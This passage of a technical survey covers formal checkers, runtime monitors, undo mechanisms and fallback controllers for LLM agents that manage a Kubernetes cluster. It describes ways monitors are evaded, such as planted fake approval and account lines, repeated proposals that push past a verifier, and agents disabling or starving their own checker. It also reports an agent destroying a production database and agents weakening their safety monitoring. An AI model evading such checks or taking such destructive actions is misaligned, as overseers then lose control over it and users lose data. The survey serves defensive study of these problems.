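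The command can read the real files, but its changes go into a temporary layer. Tether records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload. A proxy holds back network requests. If the policy permits all the actions, Tether applies the changes and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

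Tether also keeps a label on each file, such as public or secret. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a public report, copies a sensitive inventory into it, and tries to upload it again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because copying the inventory into the report changed the report's label.

System calls don't show exactly which data a program has copied, so when a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether gives the second file the first one's label. This avoids missed leaks but causes false alarms, for instance when an agent searches all files for a word and happens to open a secret one.

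The main theorem is that, under the policy used in the tests, seven properties hold for every initial state and every sequence of permitted actions, however long. For example, secret data never leaves the local network, and an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data can't gain administrator rights. Other theorems cover the policy language itself, such as the theorem that an added permission can't override an existing prohibition. A language model helped write the proofs about the policy, but this doesn't weaken them because Lean's kernel checks every step.

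The Lean definition used in the proofs is also the program that makes the live decisions. The proofs don't cover the translation from system calls to actions, which Sistla and colleagues could only test. They generated random chains of file operations and had a language model try to get around the checker. The attacks succeeded in 40% of cases against the first version and in none against the third. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name.

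On recorded runs from two benchmarks of programming and administration tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, a monitor based on a language model, caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When Auto Mode also received Tether's policy as text, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and stopped 3.5% of the harmless runs.

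These numbers probably overstate how well Tether works. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks, and their scope excludes background processes, database queries and attacks recognisable only by their meaning, such as harmful code in a file that the agent may edit. They also give no figure for the overhead, though they report that tracing system calls slowed their experiments.

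Tether would help the shop less with the cluster than with files. An agent drains a node by sending a request to Kubernetes. The proxy can hold that request back but can't try it out in the sandbox, because the pods run outside it, so the shop would still need a contract for the drain.

### What both systems trust

The trusted base contains everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold:

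| | Agenra | Tether |
|---|---|---|
| Proof and execution of the checker | Lean, its compiler and its runtime | Lean, its compiler and its runtime |
| Translation | Python code that translates policies and calls | Code that infers actions from system calls |
| Carrying out the decision | Python code that runs exactly the checked call, and tools that have only their declared effects | Operating system, tracing, temporary file layer and network proxy |
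| Information from people | Tool declarations, data classifications, lookup rules and approvals | File labels and lists of permitted paths and hosts |
| Conditions | Every relevant call passes through the checker, one at a time | The agent can't escape the sandbox or change the checker |

Neither trusted base includes the language model. Most of the remaining risk is in the code that connects the proved checker to everything outside it.

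### How calls go wrong despite a correct checker

Neither Agenra nor Tether proves complete mediation, the security requirement that every relevant action pass through the checker. Agenra's Python interface hides the checker's internals from ordinary tool calls, but it can't contain an agent that runs arbitrary Python code in the same process. A careless integration can also defeat the checker by logging a refusal as an error and then running the tool anyway. Tether's tracing stops when the main command ends, so a policy may have to prohibit background processes. An engineer can look for bypasses by switching the checker off in a test cluster and seeing whether any tool call still has an effect.

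The state can also change between the check and the execution. Suppose the checker counts three checkout pods outside node A and allows the drain, but node B fails a moment later. The drain then leaves only the single pod on C, although the checker evaluated the precondition correctly. Agenra's lock orders only the agent's own calls, so it can't prevent hardware failures or changes made by engineers or the autoscaler during that interval.

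Checking again just before execution, as ARBITER does, shortens the gap but doesn't close it. It is better for the component that makes the change to test the condition itself, as Kubernetes can for evictions. If engineers set a disruption budget of at least two running checkout pods, the cluster checks the budget at each eviction and blocks any that would violate it. The postcondition is still necessary because the cluster may block some evictions halfway through a drain.

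A disruption budget can't stop a machine from failing right after an eviction. For that, the contract needs a margin. If the shop wants two running pods even after one more node fails, the precondition becomes

pods outside the drained node − most pods on any one remaining node ≥ 2

Draining A gives 3 − 2 = 1 and draining B gives 4 − 3 = 1, so the checker refuses both. Draining C gives 5 − 3 = 2, which is acceptable. The shop could drain A only after spreading the pods more evenly or adding some.

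A contract also fails if it misdescribes the tool. In one of Agenra's tests, the researchers left out some of a tool's effects when they registered it, and the checker allowed an unlisted deletion. Tether observes effects directly, so it avoids some of these mistakes, but it can't determine whether a permitted change to a configuration file is a good one.

Finally, people approve calls they should have refused. Agenra verifies that an approval exists and matches the call, but it can't check whether the reviewer understood the consequences. A reviewer who sees dozens of requests a day will probably read some of them carelessly. Agenra limits the damage by requiring even approved calls to satisfy the other rules, so a reviewer can't accidentally release the confidential report. The shop could likewise enforce its minimum of two checkout pods regardless of what a reviewer approves.

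A run can be harmful even if every call in it satisfies its contract, as when the system performs a rollback without first making a backup. Preventing such runs requires rules about the whole sequence of calls, which the next section covers.

### Keeping the checker out of the language model's reach

These proofs all apply to a particular program with a particular policy. If the agent can edit the policy, replace the program or redirect its calls, the proofs still hold for the original checker, but that checker no longer controls what the agent does. An agent needn't be malicious to do this. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

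Telling the agent in its prompt to leave the checker alone is therefore not enough. The checker should run under an account the agent can't use, hold the only credentials for the cluster, and accept policy changes only through a channel the agent can't access.

This separation is harder in self-managing software because the checker may run in the cluster that the agent manages. The agent could drain the node on which the checker runs, scale the checker to zero copies to save memory, or change a network rule so that calls no longer reach it. Each of these might look like ordinary maintenance. The shop can run the checker on separate machines, or exclude the checker's node, service and network rules from every contract. It should also configure the cluster to refuse the agent's calls whenever the checker doesn't respond.

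## Monitoring sequences of actions during operation

A database restart can satisfy its contract and still do damage if another program is halfway through changing the structure of the database's tables (a migration). A monitor can prevent this because it checks each call against the events so far. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) argues that monitoring suits language models because it requires only their observable behaviour, not their reasoning.

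### From a rule to an automaton

The rule "never restart the database while a migration is running" involves three events: a migration starts, a migration ends, and the database restarts. To write it as a formula, engineers use the operator S (since), which looks back in the way that U looks ahead. The expression ¬end S start is true if a migration has started and none has ended since. The rule becomes

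G (restart → ¬(¬end S start))

A program can translate this formula into an automaton, which is a set of states with a rule for moving between them:

| Current state | Migration starts | Migration ends | Database restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Migrating | Free | Free |
| Migrating | Migrating | Free | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The monitor stores only the current state, so a long trace takes no more memory than a short one. Here is a morning at the online shop:

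| Time | Event | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent restarts the database | Free |
| 10:05 | A migration starts | Migrating |
| 10:07 | The agent restarts a checkout pod | Migrating |
| 10:09 | The agent proposes to restart the database | Migrating (call blocked) |
| 10:20 | The migration ends | Free |
| 10:21 | The agent restarts the database | Free |

At 10:09, the monitor checks which state the restart would lead to and blocks the call because that state is "Violated". The same call was acceptable at 10:00 and is acceptable again at 10:21. A monitor that only observed calls, without blocking them, would have entered "Violated" at 10:09 and stayed there.

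The automaton is correct for the formula, but the formula doesn't cover every case. If two migrations overlap, the end of one moves the automaton to "Free" while the other is still running, so the shop needs a separate automaton for each migration. It also needs a second rule to prevent a migration from starting during a restart, which is just as dangerous. Finally, the monitor must receive an event for every migration. If an engineer starts one by hand and no event reaches the monitor, it stays in "Free" and allows the restart.

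Such checks take very little time. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports about 1.4 microseconds for calls that need only a table lookup. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) applies the idea to an incident-response agent, whose six monitored operations include making a checkpoint and carrying out a destructive repair. Its four example runs show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would prevent harm.

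Some rules cannot be monitored with only a few fixed states. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that ordinary temporal logic can express "an alarm fires within k steps", but a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling period requires a logic that can also calculate. A shop would also need such a logic to check that no more than 5% of the past day's restarts failed.

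### Satisfied, violated or undecided

A monitor has to give its verdict on a finite trace while the run continues. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation meets the requirement, "violated" if no continuation does, and "undecided" otherwise.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) computes verdicts by rewriting the formula after each event, so that it expresses what the rest of the run must satisfy. For example, the formula ¬rollback U backup requires a backup before any rollback. A pod restart leaves it unchanged, so the verdict stays undecided. A backup reduces it to "true", and a rollback without an earlier backup reduces it to "false". Rewriting avoids building the whole automaton in advance, and that automaton can be very large for a complicated formula.

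Other requirements can never receive some of the verdicts. A monitor can never report during a run that the migration rule is satisfied, because the agent could still break it later. "Capacity is eventually restored" is a liveness property, so a monitor can never report it as violated. "Every outage is eventually followed by a recovery" stays undecided forever, since any finite trace can be extended to satisfy or violate it. An operator could easily mistake the lack of a verdict for evidence that the system is meeting the requirement.

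### What blocking can enforce

A monitor that blocks tool calls can enforce a safety property if only tool calls can violate it. Any violation would happen at a particular call, and refusing that call leaves a trace that still satisfies the property. The same is true of each later call, so the guarantee holds for runs of any length. Blocking can't guarantee a property that other events can violate. For example, the rule that checkout must always have two running pods is a safety property, but two machine failures can break it without any tool call.

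Blocking can't enforce "eventually restore capacity" either. As with the skipped measurement after a rollback, there is no forbidden call to refuse.

Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses a countdown automaton for such rules. For example, if the shop requires capacity to be restored within ten minutes, the countdown starts when capacity drops and falls by one each minute. It stops when capacity is restored, but if it reaches zero first, the automaton enters the "Violated" state.

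The monitor can now recognise a violation, but it cannot block the passing of time that completes it. To enforce the deadline, the managing system needs an action of its own. If new pods take three minutes to start, a fallback controller must add them by the seventh minute. The monitor can still help by blocking calls that would use up the remaining time, such as a five-minute diagnostic test in the sixth minute.

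### Agent-C: checking rules while the call is generated

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks a language model's tool calls against temporal rules before the calls run. In one example, a customer-service agent may look up an order only if an earlier identification call succeeded and returned that order's owner. Agent-C's trace therefore includes each call's arguments and results, along with selected facts about the tools' data.

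When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logic. The Z3 solver then checks whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If it finds one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the language model generate another.

With an open language model, Agent-C can go back to the start of the tool's name and continue from there. Companies that rent out language models don't reveal all the token probabilities, so with their models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. On retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, going back wasted an average of 18 tokens per invocation and Agent-C succeeded in 42.1% of tasks, compared with 257 tokens and 36.5% when it sent the prompt again.

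Kamath and colleagues prove that after every call Agent-C allows, the trace can still satisfy the rules, and that every run that ends normally does satisfy them. Other runs may not. For example, if the rules require the agent to close a file after opening it, and the language model stops without doing so, Agent-C marks the run as an error but doesn't close the file.

They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks with a simulated customer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B. As in SOTERIA's tests, success means completing the task without a rule violation:

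| Safeguard | Retail: conformance / success | Airline: conformance / success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% / 25.5% | 35.3% / 17.3% |
| DynaGuard (language model as judge) | 77.1% / 9.6% | 69.4% / 17.0% |
| AgentSpec (rule monitor) | 84.1% / 37.4% | 79.3% / 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% / 53.3% | 100% / 35.8% |

Conformance with Agent-C was 100% for all five language models tested. The theorems already imply this if the rules express the policy correctly, so the success rates are more informative. Blocking more than doubled success for Qwen3-32B, although AgentSpec did slightly better on the airline tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success on the retail tasks rose less, from 76.5% to 80.5%. Sonnet benefited more in 17 retail tasks where the customer tried to get the agent to break the rules. Without a safeguard, it carried out the forbidden request in 29.4% of these tasks, and with Agent-C in none.

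Agent-C's solver may take up to two minutes per check. Agent-C discards a call if the solver finds no answer in time, but a fault can spread far through a cluster during the wait. Typical delays are shorter. An average task took 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without any safeguard. Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data, but an autoscaler and several engineers change a cluster all day. A rule that refers to the number of running pods therefore needs the same precautions as a tool contract.

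### Replaying recorded attacks

Agent-C's tests used rules written for the particular application. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined how well general rules work. They replayed existing recordings, rather than running agents, through MonPoly, a monitor for a temporal logic that can also refer to data and time limits. The recordings came mainly from the benchmarks AgentDojo, in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads, such as emails, and STAC, in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads up to a harmful one.

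Five rules required approval before an agent took a destructive action, switched off protections, made a payment, sent data out, or changed devices or settings. The monitor flagged 71.8% of the 483 STAC chains and 70.1% of 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. It also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless runs, which the researchers consider too many for automatic blocking.

The monitor missed 136 STAC chains because they ended in actions that none of the five rules covered, such as calendar changes. The misses were not software errors, since three other monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged exactly the same 347 chains. In AgentDojo, the monitor raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%.

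Most of the false alarms occur because the user in AgentDojo writes one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. A rule that payments need approval therefore amounts to a ban on payments, and a list of forbidden words would have given the same verdicts. The benchmarks also lack real timestamps, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test time limits. In one of these logs, the rule allowed a data export only within 24 hours of the user's consent. MonPoly allowed the export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export 48 hours after it.

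A rule about the data in the trace worked better. It flagged payments to anyone who had not appeared earlier in the account's records as a sender or recipient, instead of flagging every unapproved payment. On the banking tasks, false alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

The researchers then attacked this rule by planting one line of text that looked like an account record and named the attacker. The monitor now accepted the attacker as a known recipient in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. A stricter version counted a recipient as known only if the name came from the response to a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted lines got past the stricter version, which flagged as many attacks and harmless runs as before. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat it.

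The shop's logs have the same problem. Anyone who can write to a log can add "restart approved by operations", so the monitor should read approvals directly from the system where people give them. The monitor also needs reliable timestamps and a record of who made each call.

### Predicting a violation

The monitors described so far intervene when the agent attempts a forbidden call, but by then it may be too late to repair the effects of the actions that led to it. Wang and Wei's ProbGuard therefore estimates how likely the agent is to break a rule later in the run.

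In ProbGuard's household example, the agent must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts becomes a state in a Markov chain, and ProbGuard estimates the probabilities of moving between states from recorded runs. If the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, the estimated probability of that step is 31/184, or about 17%. A small correction keeps possible but unobserved steps from getting a probability of zero. PRISM then computes the probability that the run stays safe from the current state. If that probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

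Without a monitor, 40.6% of household runs by an agent based on GPT-4o-mini were unsafe, and the agent completed 59.4% of its tasks. Stopping the agent, with a threshold of 0.9, reduced unsafe runs to 2.6% but also reduced completed tasks to 10.4%. With warnings, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of its tasks. The language model may disregard a warning, because it is only text added to the prompt.

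The researchers also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator whose software contains no language model. The earliest warning came 38.7 seconds before a collision, at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe run. It raised no false alarms at 0.3, where the earliest warning came 15.8 seconds before a collision.

The guarantee behind such a prediction depends on how accurately the probabilities were estimated. Wang and Wei learned each chain from 30 runs. They calculate that the driving chains would have needed 185 to 1,016 runs to bring the error below 0.1 with 95% confidence, and the household chains at least 530 for a somewhat stronger guarantee. Even an error of 0.1 would be far too large for the shop, which must distinguish 0.99 from 0.98. With 30 observations, the shop could easily overlook a serious risk. If a third restart caused an outage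 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no outage in 30 such restarts would be about 21% (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.215).

More data wouldn't correct a badly chosen set of states. In a Markov chain, the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. If "checkout is slow" is one state, the chain gives the same predictions after one restart as after five, even though the fifth may mean the agent is stuck in a loop. Wang and Wei note that their statistical bounds don't cover this kind of error. The probabilities are also estimated from recordings of a particular language model, so they may no longer hold after the provider updates that model.

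Ferrando suggests that a language model could predict how a run will continue, and that the monitor could return to ordinary checks whenever the predictions are unreliable. The same arrangement would suit ProbGuard. The shop could use predictions to intervene earlier, while an ordinary monitor still blocked the forbidden call.

### A second language model as judge

Many companies have a second language model check each proposed action against the written policy. This is easy to set up because nobody has to write the policy as a formula. But the second model's verdict is also generated text, and nobody can prove that it will reject every forbidden action. Text that misleads the agent may also mislead the second model.

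The measured error rates are high. NeMo Guardrails, which He and colleagues used with the same language model as agent and judge, reached 60.0% to 91.2% conformance, depending on the model and benchmark. DynaGuard, the judge in Kamath and colleagues' tests, produced both false negatives and false positives. On the retail tasks, it missed violations and also reduced Qwen3-32B's success rate from 25.5% to 9.6%.

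Alamdari and colleagues found that language models become less accurate at judging sequences as the relevant events move further apart and as the number of rules or types of event grows. They instead use a language model only to label the events, for instance by deciding whether a message greets the customer warmly, and then check the labelled sequence against a temporal formula. With this method, even small language models did as well as or better than the most capable ones acting as judges. The verdict is correct if the labels are, so the labelling model is again part of the trusted base.

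Ordinary code can label most tool calls from their names and arguments, but it also mislabels some. Kekatos and colleagues searched the names for "ack", short for "acknowledgement", and unintentionally counted some tools for the chat service Slack as approvals. After they fixed this and a similar error, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

A judge is still useful for harm that lies in the meaning of a text. On R-Judge, a third set of recordings, the five approval rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe cases, because most of those cases involved harm such as unsafe advice or leaked private information. The shop can use a judge without weakening its monitor if the judge may block additional calls but never override the monitor's blocks.

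### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied what happens to an agent's work when a verifier keeps rejecting its actions. They ran 2,970 episodes of τ-bench with two small open-weight language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model attempted the 50 airline and 115 retail tasks three times in each of three setups: without a verifier, with a planner and a general verifier, and with a planner and a verifier whose prompt also included the policy rules. The same language model filled all the roles. After a rejection, the agent could revise its action, but if the verifier rejected three attempts in a row, the third went ahead anyway.

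The main measure was the safe success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent completed the task without breaking a rule. The table leaves out the general verifier, whose results were similar:

| Language model and tasks | No verifier: success / safe success | Verifier with policy rules: success / safe success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
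| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

Safe success was below 5% in eleven of the twelve settings and 5.3% in the other, even though Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of forbidden actions. They attribute this contrast to the agents' inability to find a permitted alternative. Recovery, meaning success after at least one intervention, ranged from about 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on the airline tasks to nearly 0% on retail tasks. Some of these rates rest on very few cases. A separate count of GPT-OSS-20B's safety rejections gives 32% recovery from 25 cases on the airline tasks and none from three cases on the retail tasks. Setups with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

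The overhead is well documented, but the study doesn't show that enforcement prevents safe success, because safe success was already close to zero without a verifier. The verifier was also a language model, and an agent could get a forbidden action through by proposing it three times, so the experiment didn't test hard enforcement.

The three-attempt rule probably made little difference to the results. Only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a verifier reached a third rejection in a row, and counting those as failures would have removed only one success. Most violations must therefore have occurred because the verifier approved them. In GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, a checking script found invented or untraceable data in 93.7% of episodes. This is hard to reconcile with an interception rate of 94.1%, unless the verifier and the script checked for different things. In one run without a verifier, a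 customer didn't want to give any personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted this as identification.

Sah and colleagues propose that ordinary code reject any identifier that doesn't appear in an earlier tool result. This temporal rule is much like the one for payments to unknown recipients, and a monitor could enforce it without a language model.

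Studies with formal monitors on similar tasks had much better results. Agent-C raised the share of retail tasks that Qwen3-8B completed without violations from 11.3% to 42.1%, even though Qwen3-8B is smaller than both language models in the verifier study. In a study by He and colleagues, agents using SOTERIA completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks without a violation as agents using the best alternative. The studies define violations differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but these results show that strict blocking doesn't have to stop an agent from finishing its work.

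## Undoing failed actions and falling back to a simpler controller

A tool call can make an incident worse even if it satisfies its contract and every temporal rule. For example, draining a faulty node may overload the healthy ones. The managing system can then undo the change. It can also switch to a simpler controller earlier, while recovery is still possible.

### Transactional no-regression

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of agents that repairs services on Kubernetes. A detection agent detects the failure, a diagnosis agent looks for the cause, and a mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair. If the repair fails, an undo agent reverses it by a fixed procedure. Ordinary code determines which agent runs next.

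The system's safety property, transactional no-regression, requires that no repair attempt leave the cluster in a worse condition than at the start of the incident. Chen and colleagues measure the condition of a state s by its severity:

μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers, such as a maximum response time), and |L| the number of unhealthy nodes. The weights are positive, and a total outage has infinite severity. With invented weights of 1, 3 and 5, a cluster with four alerts, one broken agreement and one unhealthy node has a severity of 4 + 3 + 5 = 12.

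The guarantee needs three assumptions:

1. **One writer.** Only one agent at a time can change the cluster, and the detection and diagnosis agents can only read.
2. **Faithful undo.** The undo agent restores exactly the state that existed before the repair attempt.
3. **Bounded length.** A repair attempt has at most K commands. Chen and colleagues set K to 20, since more steps hardly improved the results.

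Each repair attempt is a transaction, a group of commands that takes effect as a whole or not at all. The mitigation agent records the current state s_pre, runs the commands and measures the severity of the resulting state s_post. It commits, which means that it keeps the changes, if s_post is not a total outage and

μ(s_post) ≤ μ(s_pre)

Otherwise it aborts, and the undo agent restores s_pre. Two of the paper's cases show both outcomes:

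| Repair attempt | Severity during the attempt | Decision | Severity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a node to new pods, evict its pods, scale the service | 12 → 18 → 9 | Commit, since 9 ≤ 12 | 12 → 9 |
| Scale a service to zero, install a faulty version, scale to three pods | 15 → 24 → 30 | Abort, since 30 > 15 | 15 → 15 |

The proof is by induction on the visible states, meaning those outside a transaction. Let b be the severity of the first visible state, when the detection agent notices the failure. Suppose the current visible state has severity at most b. If an agent only reads, the state stays the same. If a transaction commits, the commit rule ensures that the new severity is no higher than the old one. If a transaction aborts, the undo agent restores the old state. In each case, the next visible state also has severity at most b, and so does every later one.

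The induction never uses K, which only limits the length of each attempt. It doesn't need an exact undo either, because restoring the old severity would be enough. It also doesn't guarantee progress, because the commit rule accepts an unchanged severity, so the agent could keep making useless changes at a severity of 15.

### Results with old and newer language models

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with three language models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3. On the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, STRATUS with GPT-4o solved 69.2%, and the best earlier agent solved 46.2%. On 18 problems from another benchmark, ITBench, it solved 50.0%, compared with 9.2% for that benchmark's own agent. Wherever STRATUS and another agent had results with the same language model, STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many problems.

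On AIOpsLab, most of the gain came from combining retries with undo. With a single attempt, STRATUS solved 15.4% of the problems. Retrying from the state the failed attempt left raised this only to 23.1%, while undoing each failed attempt before retrying raised it to 69.2%. The retries took time, and STRATUS averaged 812 seconds per problem, compared with 223 for the best earlier agent.

On ITBench, switching off the undo agent made no difference. STRATUS solved eight of the benchmark's problems by restarting pods, which happened to remove the artificial faults and clear the alerts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting pods would often fail in practice, for example when the cause is a wrong setting that survives the restart.

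*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested STRATUS with a newer language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 90 harder problems. Some of STRATUS's developers also worked on this benchmark. STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the failures, more than any other agent, which Clark and colleagues attribute to its undo-and-retry mechanism. When its diagnosis was wrong, it still repaired 61.5% of the failures, after an average of 3.8 attempts.

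STRATUS lost its lead when the researchers added short, unrelated disturbances such as crashing pods. Its success rate fell to 61.1%, while the coding agent Claude Code, using the same language model, stayed at about 76%.

### What the proof leaves out

In the aborted repair above, the severity doubles before the undo. The intermediate values that Chen and colleagues call hidden are hidden only from the other agents. Customers notice the outage, because scaling the service to zero switches it off. The property permits any severity inside a transaction, even a total outage, in which case the undo agent would have to work in a cluster that may no longer accept commands. K doesn't limit the duration either, since a single drain can take ten minutes.

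The mitigation agent also makes its decision soon after the last command. If it restarts the leaking checkout pods, the alerts clear and the transaction commits. When checkout slows down again an hour later, a new incident begins with a new starting severity.

The proof assumes that only the agents change the cluster. But a machine can fail while the diagnosis agent is reading logs, which raises the visible severity above b. If a machine fails during a good repair, STRATUS may undo the repair. Such errors could explain part of STRATUS's drop on SREGym, although Clark and colleagues attribute the effect of the disturbances to agents that pursued the first anomaly they found.

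Severity counts alerts, so silencing an alert lowers it just as a repair would. If the agent deletes the rule behind all four alerts in the earlier example, the severity falls from 12 to 8 and the transaction commits, but checkout stays slow. STRATUS reduces this risk by also checking the pods and sending test requests before it stops. In one AIOpsLab problem, every pod appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 requests failed because the service was running the wrong program. STRATUS kept working and fixed the problem. A later section covers misleading health measures in general.

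Finally, the one-writer assumption covers only STRATUS's own agents, but the shop's autoscaler also changes the cluster. Suppose STRATUS records six checkout replicas and raises the number to eight. When a sale begins, the autoscaler raises it to ten. If STRATUS then aborts, it restores six replicas during the sale. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that systems that rewind agents need version numbers for this reason. With them, the undo agent could check that an object still has the version STRATUS wrote, and call an engineer if it doesn't.

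### What an undo cannot restore

According to *POLAR* (2026), an action in classical planning is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. STRATUS records the earlier state of each object it changes and restores the objects in reverse order. This suits Kubernetes, because a cluster returns to an earlier configuration when it receives the description of that configuration. STRATUS refuses actions it can't undo or replaces them, for instance by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that STRATUS's rules may miss some destructive commands, and that perfectly undoing changes to application data and outside services remains difficult.

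For the shop, the limits look like this:

| Action | What an undo can restore | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Scale checkout from six replicas to four | Six replicas | Orders that failed in the meantime |
| Restart a pod | A running pod | Data that existed only in its memory |
| Delete the orders database | The latest backup | Orders placed after that backup |
| Charge a customer twice | The money, through a refund | The time during which the customer lacked it |
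| Send customer data to a stranger | Nothing | Secrecy |

In July 2026, the language model Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's production database after confusing the production and test environments, as Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026). Backups saved only part of the data. Antipov presents the case as a lesson about unlimited permissions, but it also shows how important the assumption of faithful undo is. An agent could delete a database and replace it with an empty one without changing the severity, because no alert is based on the number of missing records.

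Restoring the agent itself can do further harm. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), an agent transfers $500 to Bob under a random reference number. Bob's receipt service then sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. An operator restores the agent from a checkpoint made before the transfer. The agent then repeats the transfer under a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a second payment. Ordinary code could prevent the second payment by storing one reference number per payment outside the checkpoint.

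Delaying such effects is safer than reversing them. *Cordon* (2026) holds an agent's changes back until the whole transaction succeeds. In its tests, discarding the changes took a median of about four milliseconds. This doesn't work when the agent needs a real reply from the outside service before it can continue. For such cases, the shop could adopt the rule in *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for security operations. Under this rule, the agent may take only reversible actions on its own, and a person must authorise the others. The agent must also supply a reversal script for each action, but a script written by a language model needs testing before anyone relies on it.

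Existing undo functions often disappoint their users. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 public reports of people using recovery functions in agent software. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one and 45 a failure. Of the 15 reports about rollback, one described a full success. Most of the reports come from public bug trackers, where people write mainly about problems, so the numbers aren't failure rates, but the reports do show typical faults. The undo command of the coding agent Aider also erased a user's own unsaved changes, and Kilo Code's reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. None of the 38 products in the study could compensate for outside effects, for example by refunding a payment.

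*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) has the agent repair its own mistakes. After a tool call, the agent checks for incidents that its developers have described in plain language, such as a sensitive file copied to an unprotected folder, and follows the developers' instructions for repairing them. Detection and repair each succeeded in over 90% of tests. But the language model itself judges whether an incident has occurred, so the method has measured success rates but no guarantee. Deleting the copied file also doesn't help if someone has already read it.

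### The Simplex design

Undo begins after an action has done damage, while the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, intervenes earlier. It was meant to let engineers try new control software on running equipment without first proving it correct. An advanced but untrusted controller normally makes the decisions. A switching rule monitors the system and, when necessary, hands control to a verified fallback controller. Sha cites as an example the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller uses control laws from the older 747.

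For self-managing software, the language model is the untrusted controller. The switching rule relies on a set F of states from which the fallback controller can keep the requirement satisfied. F can be smaller than the set W behind the safe action sets, because W allows for the best possible controller and F only for this one. If the cluster is in state s, and the fallback controller could next take over after time T, the language model may take action a only if

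Reach(s, a, T) ⊆ F

Reach(s, a, T) contains every state that can occur within time T if the managing system carries out action a. Waiting for the language model also counts as an action. If even waiting violates the condition, the fallback controller takes over immediately. It can still succeed because the previous check established that the current state would be in F. The argument holds whatever the language model proposes, as long as the system starts in F and the assumptions about the environment are correct.

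The condition also blocks irreversible damage. Deleting the orders database leads to a state outside F because no fallback controller can recover orders that aren't in any backup. POLARIS, the planner described in the first section, divides the work similarly, but its rule-based controller reacts to a fixed response-time limit, not to a calculation of whether recovery is still possible.

### Timing when the language model takes seconds to answer

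Version 42 of the checkout slowly fills its memory. Suppose memory use must never exceed 95% and rises by at most 0.2 percentage points per second. The fallback controller rolls back to version 41, which stops the rise within 60 seconds. Memory use can rise by up to 12 percentage points during the rollback, so F contains the states in which memory use is at most 83%.

The switching rule runs every 10 seconds, and memory use can rise by 2 points between checks. The managing system may therefore wait for the language model as long as memory use is at most 81%. If it calls the language model at 65%, memory use may reach that limit after 80 seconds. After 90 seconds, memory use may reach 83%, and the rollback has to start. Memory use is then at most 95% when the rollback ends.

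The time available shrinks quickly if the memory fills faster:

| Fastest rise in memory use | Time for the language model, starting at 65% |
|---|---|
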